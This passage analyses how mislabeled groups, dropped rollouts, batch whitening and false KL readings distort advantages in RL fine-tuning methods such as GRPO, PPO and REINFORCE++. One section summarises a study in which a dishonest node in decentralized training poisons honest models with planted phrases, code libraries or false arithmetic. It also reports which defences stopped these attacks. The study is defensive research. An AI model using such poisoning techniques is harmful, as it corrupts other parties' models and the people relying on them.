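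A wrong group label, like an altered reward, can reverse the sign of a sibling's advantage only if the rewards are graded. Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four answers to another prompt 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the 4 and the 7 exchange labels, the GRPO advantage of the answer that scored 4 falls from 1.34 to −1.65, and that of the answer that scored 7 rises from −1.34 to 1.65. The answer that scored 3 stays in its group, but its advantage falls from 0.45 to −0.11 because the 7 raises the group's mean from 2.5 to 3.25.

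These exchanges are hard to detect from training logs. In the pass/fail example, the mean reward over both groups is 0.5 before and after any of them. The training library Swift logs the standard deviation of rewards within each group, averaged over groups. In the exchange shown in the table, this would rise from 0.331 to 0.433, and both values are ordinary. Swift also logs the share of samples whose group has identical rewards throughout. This share would rise after the exchange that leaves both groups uniform, but many groups are uniform anyway.

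### Missing rollouts

A group can also lose members when agent runs crash or exceed a time limit and the trainer drops them before computing advantages. Suppose a timeout filter removes four of the seven failures from the hard prompt's group. The mean reward rises from 0.125 to 0.25, and the GRPO advantage of the success falls from 2.646 to 1.732. The advantage of each remaining failure falls from −0.378 to −0.577. These are the same values as in a group of eight with two successes, because GRPO advantages in a pass/fail group depend only on the share of successes.

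When a group has one success and $n$ failures, the GRPO advantages are $\sqrt n$ for the success and $-1/\sqrt n$ for each failure, so removing a failure lowers the success's advantage. Under RLOO, the success's baseline is the average of the other rollouts' rewards, which is zero however many failures remain, so its advantage stays at 1.

| Failures left beside one success | GRPO: success | GRPO: each failure | RLOO: success | RLOO: each failure |
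|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.646 | −0.378 | 1 | −0.143 |
| 3 | 1.732 | −0.577 | 1 | −0.333 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

For any rewards, removing rollout $j$ changes the group mean by $(\bar r-r_j)/(G-1)$. Removing a below-average rollout therefore raises the mean against which the remaining rewards are compared, and removing an above-average one lowers it.

Dropping a run has a different effect from giving it a reward of zero. Suppose five of eight runs succeed and the other three time out. If the grader records the timeouts as failures, GRPO gives each an advantage of −1.291, and the model learns to avoid whatever made them slow. If the trainer drops them, the five remaining rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group does nothing to discourage slow runs. A developer may still prefer to drop them if an overloaded machine caused the timeouts, since the penalty would then be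 reward noise.

Missing runs are rarely a random sample. If four of eight runs succeed and the filter removes two of the successes because they are slow, the two fast successes each get an advantage of 1.414 instead of 1, and the slow ones get none. Training then favours speed even though no grader scored it.

The update also depends on whether the filter acts before or after the trainer computes the advantages. If it removes the four failures afterwards, the success keeps its advantage of 2.646 and the other three failures keep −0.378 each, but the advantages that reach the optimizer sum to 1.51 instead of zero.

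### How trainers assign rollouts to groups

The library verl groups by identifier. Its code collects the rewards that share an identifier and computes the mean and standard deviation of each collection, wherever the rollouts stand in the batch. Nothing in these functions checks that a collection has the intended size, so the code processes a group that has lost four members like any other. (Its standard deviation divides by G − 1, which makes the advantages in a group of eight about 6% smaller than those above.)

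Other code groups rewards by position. In the usage example for twinkle-kit, another training library, a function takes a flat list of eight rewards and cuts it into blocks of four, the number of answers per prompt. This works as long as the list is complete and in order. The rewards in the example are 0, 1, 0, 1 for the first prompt and 1, 0, 0, 0 for the second. Suppose the first value goes missing and a later step appends a 0 to restore the length. The blocks are now 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0. The second prompt's only success is now in the first prompt's block, where its distance from the mean is 0.25 instead of 0.75, and the other answers to the second prompt produce no signal. An error in position can shift every later group in the batch, while an error in identifiers affects only the mislabeled groups.

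A filter or a corrupted identifier can leave a rollout alone in its group, and the formulas then have nothing to compare it with. The functions in verl handle this case in different ways:

| Function in verl | Advantage of a rollout without siblings |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with or without division by the standard deviation | Its raw reward |
| RLOO | Its raw reward |
| RLOO, vectorized version | 0 |
| Pass@k version of GRPO | None: the program stops with an error |

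So two versions of RLOO in the same file, meant to compute the same thing, treat a lone rollout differently. Under the GRPO rule, a lone failure gets an advantage of 0, so the update does not discourage it. A lone success gets 1, more than it would get in the easy group and less than in the hard one. The effect can be larger with a reward model. Because a single reward has no spread to divide by, a lone answer that scores 9 gets an advantage of 9, far above the maximum of 2.646 for a full group of eight.

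The Pass@k version in verl is also the most sensitive to an extra member. It gives a nonzero advantage only to the best answer in a group. That advantage is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by the standard deviation by default. When the moved success joins the hard prompt's group, the two best rewards are both 1, so the gap is zero and every answer in the group gets zero advantage because of one wrong label.

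### Filters that keep or discard whole groups

DAPO discards every group whose rewards are all equal, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains. In a group of eight with only one success or only one failure, the model therefore trains on the other seven rollouts only if that one stays in the group. Most mixed groups on very hard or very easy prompts are like this. If the one rollout times out or is labeled as part of another group, the filter discards the other seven, even though no reward was changed. DAPO samples more prompts to fill the batch, so losing that rollout also affects whether the model trains on some other prompt.

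*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test to decide more of the training procedure. It first samples a few answers per prompt, for example five. If at least one is correct, the prompt counts as regular, and the trainer uses all the answers with a nonzero advantage. If none is correct, the model samples a second, more varied round of answers, for example 20. The trainer computes advantages over that round and then discards the failures, which in practice are over 95% of the samples. It trains on the successes and stores them in a buffer for reuse in later updates. It also filters out overlong answers.

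If one success is recorded in a first round of five, it gets an advantage of 2, its siblings get −0.5 each, and there is no second round. If no success is recorded, the model makes 20 more attempts. A single success among those gets an advantage of 4.36, and the trainer uses it without its failed siblings, then reuses it from the buffer. A success with the wrong group label in the first round therefore prevents the second round. In the second round, such a success enters the buffer and affects more than one update. The argument for the method is that the model otherwise learns nothing from hard prompts. *EFRame* reports a 36.5% improvement over GRPO on a set of geometry problems.

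### When a rollout's own behaviour selects its siblings

In the cases so far, something outside the rollout decided which group it joined. A trainer can also group rollouts by what they did, and then each rollout's behavior affects which other rollouts it is compared with.

Suppose four of eight agent runs on one prompt use a search tool. Three of those four succeed, as does one of the four that don't search. If all eight runs form one group, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to 2 for the runs with search and −2 for the others, so training favours searching. If the trainer instead compares runs only with others that used the same tools, a success with search gets 0.577 and a success without it gets 1.732. This measures more fairly how well each run used its tools, but the advantages within each group add up to zero. The update therefore no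 longer favours searching, even though the runs with search succeeded three times as often.

A run can also switch groups. If one of the failing runs without search makes a single pointless search call, it joins the search group, and its advantage falls from −0.577 to −1.225. The advantages of the successes with search rise from 0.577 to 0.816 because their group now contains another failure, while the advantage of the lone success without search falls from 1.732 to 1.414. Nobody has altered a record, since the run did call the tool.

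Milder forms of this dependence exist in verl. An estimator listed as OPO weights each reward in the baseline by the answer's length. In a group of four successes and four failures, all 500 tokens long, the baseline is 0.5. If one failure runs to 4,500 tokens, the baseline falls to 0.25. The successes' advantages then rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the failures' advantages shrink from −0.5 to −0.25, so the one long failure weakens the penalty on the others.

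Another estimator in verl computes a separate baseline for each token position, using only the rollouts that are still running at that position. Once every sibling has finished, the longest rollout's remaining tokens have a baseline of zero by default, so they keep the raw reward, as in a rollout without siblings. With rewards of 0 and 1, these extra tokens have an advantage of 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the extra text of a failed rollout isn't discouraged.

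### Rollouts from untrusted contributors

The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained produced the rollouts, which may not be true in decentralized training. Several independent computers, called nodes, generate answers and send them to one another as text. Each node scores all the answers it receives, computes the advantages and updates its own copy of the model. GRPO suits this arrangement because text is far smaller than the gradients that other forms of distributed training exchange. However, exchanging answers also lets an unknown participant put a rollout into another node's group.

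*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025; later published in Findings of ACL 2026) tested what a dishonest node can do with that access. The dishonest node submits answers that earn a full reward but also contain something unwanted. The honest nodes score these answers correctly by the rules they have, so no reward is falsified. The attack works because one advantage multiplies every token of an answer. When a correct answer scores better than the other answers in its group, training reinforces its unwanted words along with its reasoning. The attack exploits a weak grader, and control over group membership makes it effective.

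The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and coding tasks. Each batch had 32 prompts, with 12 answers per prompt. One of the four nodes was malicious and produced 25% of the answers. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds and measured how often the honest nodes' models produced the unwanted content over 100 updates.

Training can be divided among nodes in two ways. In horizontal training, all nodes answer the same prompts, and the dishonest node contributes 3 of the 12 answers in every group. In vertical training, each node picks its own prompts and generates complete groups, so the dishonest node fully controls 8 of the 32 groups.

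| Unwanted content | Attacker controls | Effect on the honest models | Check of token probabilities | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Part of every group | In almost 100% of answers within 40 updates | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A code library that the attacker might own | Part of every group | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The equation 2 + 2 = 5 | Whole groups | In about 90% of answers | Did not stop it | Attack worked until update 50, then the models unlearned it |
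| Needlessly long reasoning | Whole groups | Answer length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The equation attack stayed below 100% partly because the models sometimes produced other wrong sums, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which the measure did not count. The honest models' accuracy fell sharply on held-out questions that require adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The phrase and code attacks gave similar results when switched to vertical training, but the answer-length attack was much stronger in horizontal training. The equation attack needs vertical training because the attacker has to choose suitable questions.

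### Why control of a whole group matters

More malicious answers in a group means more copies of the unwanted content in the gradient, but also a smaller advantage for each copy. Blagoev and colleagues study this trade-off by multiplying the advantage of a malicious answer by the malicious share of the group, $q$. If malicious answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the product simplifies to

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

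It peaks at 0.5 when half the group is malicious. It is 0.4 when one fifth is malicious and 0.433, or 87% of the maximum, at the 25% share used in the main experiments. With one malicious answer in twelve, it is still 55% of the maximum.

The assumption that all other answers fail is realistic only early in training or on hard prompts. If malicious answers make up a quarter of a group, the product of their share and their advantage is 0.433 when every honest answer fails, 0.226 when 40% of honest answers succeed, and 0.105 when 80% do. If all succeed, every reward in the group is equal and the unwanted content gets no reinforcement. In a simulation with graded rewards, Blagoev and colleagues also found that better honest models weaken the attack, though it remained strong at an average honest reward of 0.4. When they trained 3-billion-parameter models, most attacks took longer to succeed.

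An attacker who controls a whole group does not face this limit, because the group contains no honest answers and the attacker also sets the baseline. Consistent with this, when Blagoev and colleagues reduced the share of malicious answers, the phrase attack in horizontal training eventually failed, but the equation attack in vertical training weakened very little.

Hiding the correct answers from the nodes did not help either. In two experiments, the dishonest node estimated each correct answer by majority vote over several attempts, and the attacks worked about as well as before.

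### The two defences and the KL penalty

The first defence applies when all nodes hold the same model. Each node runs an incoming answer through its own copy and checks that every token is among the 50 most likely at its position, since the models sample only from those. The irrelevant phrase and the code library fail this check. The equation usually passes, because a small model gives "5" a reasonable probability after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, reports in its blog post *Hail to the Thief* that the check catches roughly 20% of manipulated equations. Needlessly long answers pass because the attacker takes them from the model itself. If every node used reproducible arithmetic and published its random seed, the others could regenerate each answer exactly and reject any that differed. Blagoev and colleagues propose this but did not build it.

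The second defence also works when nodes hold different models. A separate 14-billion-parameter model reads each answer, writes a short criticism and accepts or rejects the answer. A rejection sets the reward to zero. In a test on submitted answers, this judge accepted 1.5% of those with manipulated equations and 3.75% of those with the irrelevant phrase. It also accepted only about 75% of correct reference solutions, and a false rejection has the same effect as an erased success. When the judge did not write a criticism, it accepted 95% of the reference solutions but also 86% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. A 32-billion-parameter judge still accepted 37% of the answers with that phrase, perhaps because it concentrated on the mathematics.

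According to Gensyn, the researchers could not use the judge successfully on coding tasks, but the paper reports that the judge stopped the code attack completely.

Blagoev and colleagues also tried using the model being trained as its own judge. It ended up accepting everything, because training never rewarded its verdicts, only its answers.

Blagoev and colleagues tested a KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy that holds the model close to its original behaviour, which did not include the unwanted content. They repeated the phrase attack with penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty offered minimal protection and slowed useful learning in runs without an attacker.

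None of these attacks was designed to evade a defence, so the results are a best case for the defences. An attacker who knew about the judge could try to write answers that manipulate it. The attacks were also run in the laboratory. Blagoev and colleagues know of a few test deployments of decentralized reinforcement learning, but none that pays its participants.

### Does centralized training remove the problem?

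Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that GRPO offers "no injection surface" to someone who wants to corrupt preference data (human judgments about which of two answers is better). They reason that the model generates its own answers and a fixed rule scores them, so no outside labels enter the process. They acknowledge the attack on decentralized training but exclude it because they assume a centralized pipeline with a trusted compute provider.

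The argument is sound within those assumptions, and a central operator who generates all the rollouts does exclude the dishonest node. But it covers less than the phrase suggests, because it relies on GRPO having no learned reward model. Some GRPO runs use one, including the mathematics run from which Li, Tian and colleagues took their scores. If that reward model was trained on preference data, outside labels can influence the rewards again.

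Trusting the provider also gives the operator little assurance that group membership is correct. A misassigned identifier, a shifted list or a timeout filter changes advantages on the operator's own machines even if no outsider is involved. An agent in training may also run code on those machines, and one agent run can slow down or crash another even when the provider is honest.

Sanderson and colleagues' main result is a further reason for caution. They poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier training stage, and the preference data for PPO. Neither attack achieved much alone, but together they succeeded on the larger models, and the researchers conclude that checking each stage separately underestimates the risk. They did not test a pipeline that included GRPO, so their case for GRPO's robustness rests only on its design.

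## How normalizing over a whole batch spreads a change

In GRPO and RLOO, an altered reward changes advantages only within its own group. Many trainers also rescale advantages over a much larger set of rollouts, so the altered reward also changes the advantages of answers to unrelated prompts. This rescaling is common in PPO, whose advantage formula does not otherwise include rewards from other rollouts.

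### From a reward to a whitened advantage in PPO

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their procedure turns a score into an advantage as follows:

1. The reward model scores the finished answer. The trainer assigns this score to the last token and gives every token a KL penalty. In one of their examples the score is 4.50, and all the other token rewards are KL penalties.
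2. The trainer may whiten these token rewards (an optional step).
3. The value function, which starts as a copy of the reward model, makes a prediction at every token.
4. The trainer combines rewards and predictions into one advantage per token.
5. The trainer whitens the advantages and passes them to the policy loss.

Whitening an advantage $A_t$ means computing

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{A_t-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

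where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all advantages in the minibatch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only the whitening steps combine figures from different rollouts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this normalization changes the direction of the gradient and depends on which batch supplies the statistics, though it often helps in practice.

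Without whitening, a false reward in PPO leaves all other rollouts' advantages in that batch unchanged. It still affects later batches, because the trainer fits the value network to past returns, and a false return shifts weights that the network uses for every prompt. The next batch's value predictions, and therefore its advantages, are then slightly wrong. The size of the error depends on the learning rate and on how similar the texts are, so no simple formula gives it.

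*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) recommends omitting advantage whitening from PPO. Whitening subtracts the mean, which can turn a small positive advantage negative, and divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies estimation noise when the deviation is small. Without whitening, the training reward was about the same and validation results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, were better.

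### Why whitening rewards is a separate problem

Whitening removes the mean from advantages but not from rewards. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs OpenAI's 2019 PPO code, includes the function used for both. For rewards, the function adds the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation, though the text beside the code describes this switch backwards. In the example given, nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0 become rewards between 0.05 and 3.15, and their mean remains 1.6.

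A blog post by liujch1998 argues that PPO doesn't need reward whitening. Reward whitening multiplies every token's reward by one number and adds another. A value function can learn the same transformation, and advantage whitening then removes the remaining factor. The argument assumes batches large enough that their statistics stay close to those of the whole population. One false reward can move a single batch's statistics away from the population's before the value function has had time to adjust.

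Suppose a batch contains 512 answers of 50 tokens each. Half succeed and score 1, and the other half fail and score 0. There is no KL penalty or discounting. After reward whitening, the total reward over an answer is 5.53 for a success and −4.53 for a failure. For an easy prompt with a 90% success rate, a well-fitted value function predicts 4.52, so a success has an advantage of about 1 at its first token.

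If one success in the next batch has a recorded score of 100, the whitened total falls to 1.18 for every other success and becomes −0.40 for each failure. The value function still predicts 4.52 for the easy prompt, so a correct answer has an advantage of −3.34. It predicts −3.52 for a hard prompt with a 10% success rate, so a failure has an advantage of 3.12. Advantage whitening doesn't restore the correct signs if the predictions depend only on the prompt and the token's position. Training then discourages correct answers to easy prompts and encourages wrong answers to hard ones, because one reward changed the scale of all the others.

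### One flip and one outlier among 1,024

Advantage whitening spreads a change across more rollouts than group normalization does, but a small change affects each one much less. In a batch of 1,024 pass/fail rewards, flipping one from fail to pass raises the mean by about 0.001. If half the answers succeed and the trainer whitens the rewards directly, the flip changes every other advantage by only 0.2%, from 1 to 0.998 or from −1 to −1.002. Lambert gives sample code that subtracts the batch's mean reward without dividing by anything. With that code, the flip lowers every other advantage by 1/1,024.

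A large batch gives less protection when successes are rare. If only one of the 1,024 answers succeeds, its whitened advantage is 31.98. A false success elsewhere in the batch reduces this by 29%, to 22.61, because it doubles the number of recorded successes. It would also double the number in a group of eight with one real success.

An unbounded value can do more damage. Take 1,024 advantages with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replace one that was 0 with 100. The mean rises to 0.098 and the standard deviation to 3.28. Whitening therefore shrinks the differences between all the other advantages, including those for unrelated prompts, to 30% of their former size. Advantages between 0 and 0.098 also turn negative, which is about 4% of them if they follow a normal distribution.

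The table repeats the calculation for sets of other sizes.

| Advantages whitened together | Standard deviation after the change | Size that the other differences keep | Altered advantage after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.09 | 3% | 2.64 |
| 128 | 8.86 | 11% | 11.20 |
| 512 | 4.53 | 22% | 22.05 |
| 1,024 | 3.28 | 30% | 30.46 |
| 8,192 | 1.49 | 67% | 67.10 |

A larger batch preserves more of the other rollouts' signal, but the altered rollout can also have a larger advantage. The upper bound of $\sqrt{G-1}$ for a group applies to any set of $G$ whitened numbers, so it is about 32 for a batch of 1,024, compared with 2.646 for a group of eight.

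The division shrinks the contributions of all the other rollouts in absolute terms, so any KL penalty or other term that the trainer adds separately to the loss counts for more in that update. It does not by itself give the altered rollout more weight relative to the others. Without whitening, the altered rollout's advantage would be 100 and a typical one about 1, which is nearly the same ratio as with whitening.

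### Normalizing over the global batch in REINFORCE++

Some newer methods are built around batch statistics. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes PPO's value function and normalizes over the global batch, meaning all the rollouts collected for a training step. In the basic version, the model writes one answer per prompt, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalties from its reward and whitens the result. Because each prompt has only one answer, a false reward spreads only to answers to other prompts.

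The second version samples several answers per prompt and combines both kinds of comparison:

$$A'_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(r),\qquad \tilde A_i=\frac{A'_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A')+\epsilon}$$

A false reward first shifts the advantages of the other rollouts in its group through the group mean, then rescales those of the whole batch through the standard deviation. The verl library also includes GDPO, which follows a similar sequence. It normalizes each reward component within the group, takes a weighted sum of the components and whitens that sum over the batch.

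Hu and colleagues support the change by proving that GRPO's advantage is biased in small groups, assuming normally distributed rewards. As the number of rewards grows, their mean and standard deviation approach constants, and dividing by a constant changes only the step size. They conclude that with a typical global batch of 1,024 or more, the method is "robust to outliers". That conclusion goes further than the proof, which covers random variation in untampered rewards and does not limit how far one false reward can move the statistics. In the example above, a single value more than tripled the standard deviation of 1,024 advantages. Hu and colleagues also clip rewards to fixed bounds, and it is this clipping, rather than the large batch, that would keep such a value out.

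For pass/fail rewards, the second version of REINFORCE++ removes one weakness of GRPO. If one of eight failed rollouts falsely receives partial credit of 0.01, its advantage under GRPO is 2.646. Under the second version of REINFORCE++, with a batch standard deviation of 0.35, it is only 0.025.

The benefit of normalizing over the batch disappears when nearly all rewards in the batch agree. Suppose 128 groups of eight answers all succeed, but the grader marks one answer as a failure. Every group-centred reward is zero except in that group, so the batch standard deviation is 0.029. The misgraded answer gets an advantage of −29.9, and the other seven in its group get 4.28 each. GRPO would give −2.646 and 0.378, so normalizing over the batch makes the effect about 11 times as large. A filter that discards groups with identical rewards wouldn't help, because it would leave only the corrupted group.

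*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found a related problem that occurs without tampering. When rewards were highly concentrated, their standard deviation quickly became small, and dividing by it made the advantages too large. Dropping the division made training more stable. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* reports the same pattern in PPO, where whitened advantages grew as the model came close to solving its training set.

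### Does the scope of normalization matter in ordinary training?

Results are mixed on whether using batch statistics produces better models. Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 competition questions to test for overfitting. GRPO scored 95% on those questions and 0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. On five mathematics benchmarks where the model could use Python, their second version averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. They also cite a larger study, ScaleRL, in which batch-level normalization did slightly better than prompt-level normalization.

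*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, compared advantage normalization within a minibatch, within a group and not at all. It found no significant difference in evaluation scores or in the growth of answer length, and Mistral chose minibatch normalization.

None of these experiments included a deliberately altered reward. The difference can be small on average in ordinary training and still be large in the rare batch that contains an extreme value.

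### Minibatch, device or global batch

Implementations of the same method can differ in which rollouts share a mean and standard deviation. RLinf's *REINFORCE++* documentation describes normalization across the whole batch, while Swift lets users choose the scope. The table compares several cases.

| Code or recipe | What the trainer normalizes together |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's PPO code from 2019, as described by Hugging Face | One minibatch |
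| PPO by Huang and colleagues | The full batch of 512, which forms a single minibatch |
| PPO and REINFORCE++ in verl | All answer tokens in the batch that the calling code supplies |
| REINFORCE++ in RLinf | The whole batch |
| *Magistral* | One minibatch |
| Swift | One group by default, the whole batch as an option |

When advantages are normalized over fewer rollouts, an extreme value affects fewer of them but weakens their signal more. If a batch of 512 is split into four equal minibatches and each is whitened separately, an advantage of 100 reduces the differences between the other 127 advantages in its minibatch to 11% of their original size. Whitening over the full batch reduces the differences between all 511 others to 22%.

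The protection is temporary if the trainer goes through the batch several times. OpenAI's code shuffles the rollouts before each pass, so the altered rollout shares a minibatch with a different set of rollouts each time. After four passes, an average of 68% of the other rollouts will have shared a minibatch with it at least once.

When a batch is split across several devices, how far a false reward spreads also depends on whether the devices share their statistics. The whitening function in verl, reproduced in the file *torch functional*, does not exchange data between devices. If eight devices each called it on 128 of 1,024 rollouts, each would use its own mean, and a false reward would affect only the 127 other rollouts on its device. A distributed version can instead sum the values, their squares and their count across all devices. Every device then uses the same mean and standard deviation,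 so a false reward on one device affects the rollouts on all the others.

### Long rollouts count more often

Hu and colleagues describe their statistics as covering all N samples, which weights each rollout equally. The version in verl calculates them over tokens. According to the documentation for a function adapted from verl in ModelScope's `trinity.algorithm.utils` module, a mask selects the elements used for the mean and variance. The mask excludes the padding that brings short answers to equal length but includes every token of the answer, so a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as a 100-token one.

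Suppose 1,023 rollouts have 500 tokens each and one has 16,000. The long rollout makes up 3% of the tokens but only 0.1% of the rollouts. Flipping its pass/fail reward therefore moves the mean by 0.03 when the mean is taken over tokens, compared with 0.001 when each rollout counts equally. If every token of the long rollout has an advantage of 100, the standard deviation rises to about 17, and normalizing shrinks the differences between the other rollouts to 6% of their original size. The mean rises to 3.03, so any rollout whose advantage was below 3.03 now has a negative advantage, and training discourages nearly every other answer in the batch.

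Token weighting can also create an advantage where the rewards provide none. Suppose verl's version of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline processes two prompts with four answers each. For the first prompt, two answers of 500 tokens each succeed and two of 1,500 tokens each fail. For the second prompt, all four answers fail, with 1,000 tokens each. Subtracting the group means gives 0.5 for the successful answers and −0.5 for the failed ones in the first group, and 0 for every answer in the second.

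The long failures lower the token average to −0.125. Whitening subtracts that average, so all four failed answers to the second prompt receive an advantage of 0.378. Training makes them more likely because the failures on another prompt were long. If the trainer weighted rollouts equally, the average would be zero and those four answers would add nothing to the gradient.

### Shared denominators in the loss

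A long rollout can also lower the weight of other rollouts through the loss, as it does within a group under TRL's default GRPO loss. verl's "token-mean" mode divides the summed token losses by the number of tokens in the global batch. If one of 1,024 rollouts grows from 500 to 16,000 tokens while the rest stay at 500, each token's weight falls by 3%. In a batch of only eight rollouts, the same change would raise the total from 4,000 to 19,500 tokens, and each token would keep 21% of its former weight.

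Other modes in verl sum or average the token losses within each rollout, then divide by the number of rollouts, so one rollout's length doesn't affect the weight of the others. One of these modes also divides by the padded width of the batch unless the user sets a constant. If the trainer pads every answer to the length of the longest, one long rollout again reduces the weight of all the others.

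Gradient-norm clipping also scales all rollouts' terms together, because it shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit. A false reward that makes one rollout's term very large can therefore weaken every other rollout's contribution, even in PPO without whitening.

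## How a false KL statistic changes later updates

The trainer recalculates the mean and standard deviation used for whitening on each batch, but some trainers carry other statistics from one update to the next. The main example is the adaptive KL controller, which adjusts the penalty coefficient β after each update according to the measured KL divergence. If the measurement is false, later updates apply the wrong penalty to every prompt.

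### Two rules for adjusting the penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced the controller that several language-model libraries later copied. Their runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary to reach it. The code that Hugging Face reconstructed from OpenAI's 2019 project does this in two steps:

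$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\left(1+e_t\,\frac{n}{H}\right)$$

The first step calculates the relative error between the measured and the target divergence and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second multiplies that error by the number of samples in the update, $n$, divided by a constant called the horizon, $H$, and scales β by the result. A reading above the target raises β, which pulls the model back towards the original, and a reading below the target lowers it. (Hugging Face's text describes the divergence as one between the current and the previous policy, but the formula of Ziegler and colleagues compares the current policy with the original model.)

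Schulman and colleagues proposed an older rule as an alternative to PPO's limit on probability ratios. It measures the divergence between the model before and after a single update. The trainer halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is more than 1.5 times the target. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best setting of this rule scored 0.74 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed penalty and 0.82 for the ratio limit.

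The table shows the factor by which one KL reading changes β under each rule, assuming 512 samples per update and a horizon of 10,000 for the rule of Ziegler and colleagues.

| Measured KL as a multiple of the target | Ziegler and colleagues | Schulman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.005 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.010 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 1.010 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 2 |

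The halving and doubling rule leaves β unchanged after small errors but changes it sharply after large ones. Ten false high readings in a row multiply β by 1,024 under this rule and by 1.11 under the other rule. β also recovers faster under the halving and doubling rule once the readings are correct again. Schulman and colleagues found that the starting value of β hardly matters because β adjusts so quickly.

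### How fast β can move

For the tasks in which the model continued a text in a given style, Hugging Face lists an initial coefficient β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and a horizon of 10,000. With a batch of 512, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization, β can change by at most 0.2 × 512/10,000, or 1.02%, per update. One false reading, however extreme, can therefore move β from 0.15 only as far as 0.1485 or 0.1515.

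The effects of repeated false readings compound. β doubles after about 68 updates if every reading is at least 20% above the target ($1.01024^{68}\approx 2$), and halves after about 67 if every reading is at least 20% below it. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million samples, or about 3,900 batches of 512, so 68 updates is less than 2% of such a run. After 500 such high readings, β would be 163 times its starting value, because the code sets no upper bound.

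The speed depends on the batch size, because the number of samples appears in the formula:

| Samples per update, horizon 10,000 | Largest change in β per update | Updates to double β | Updates to halve β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.0% | 68 | 67 |
| 1,024 | 2.0% | 34 | 33 |
| 8,192 | 16.4% | 5 | 4 |

A trainer that keeps the 2019 horizon but collects 1,024 prompts with eight rollouts each loses most of the protection that the small steps gave. The formula published by Ziegler and colleagues avoids this by using a constant gain of 0.1 in place of $n/H$. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same controller with a gain generally set to 0.2, so β could change by 4% per update and double in 18 updates.

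*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by an exponential of the difference between the measured and target divergence. The formula does not clip this difference, but it keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. A single extreme reading could therefore move β to one of those bounds, but even repeated false readings could not move it past them.

### When every reading is half the true value

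A controller can also hold the true divergence at the wrong value. Suppose the target is 6 and the trainer always reports half the true divergence, perhaps because of an altered scaling factor. When the true divergence is 6, the controller receives 3 and lowers β. The model moves further from the original, and β stops falling only when the reported value reaches 6, at a true divergence of 12. In general, if the trainer reports a fraction $c$ of the true divergence, the true divergence settles at the target divided by $c$, provided that changes in β can move the model that far.

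The halving and doubling rule leaves β unchanged across a range of divergences, not just at one value. If the readings are half the true value, β stays unchanged whenever the true divergence is between 1.33 and 3 times the target.

How long the drift takes depends on how quickly the model responds to β. In Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the rewards of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, that policy's divergence from the original model is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Doubling the divergence then requires β to fall to 71% of its value, from 0.15 to 0.106. If the model always stayed at this optimum, the true divergence would reach 9.6 after about 23 updates with a batch of 512. The rest of the drift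 would be slower, because the reported value would by then be within 20% of the target. A real model needs time to adapt, so both stages would take longer.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to write positive text and found that a larger divergence brought a higher reward but less natural text. For the style tasks, they asked people to judge only style, so they relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A run that drifts to a divergence of 12 can therefore look successful, because its reward has gone up and its reported divergence is exactly on target.

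### One extreme rollout

A false value for one rollout can shift the batch's average KL divergence, because the average depends on every rollout. Suppose 511 of 512 rollouts have an average divergence of 6 nats. Reaching the 20% limit means raising the batch mean by 1.2 nats, so the remaining rollout's value must be 512 × 1.2 ≈ 614 nats above the others' average, and any larger value has the same effect.

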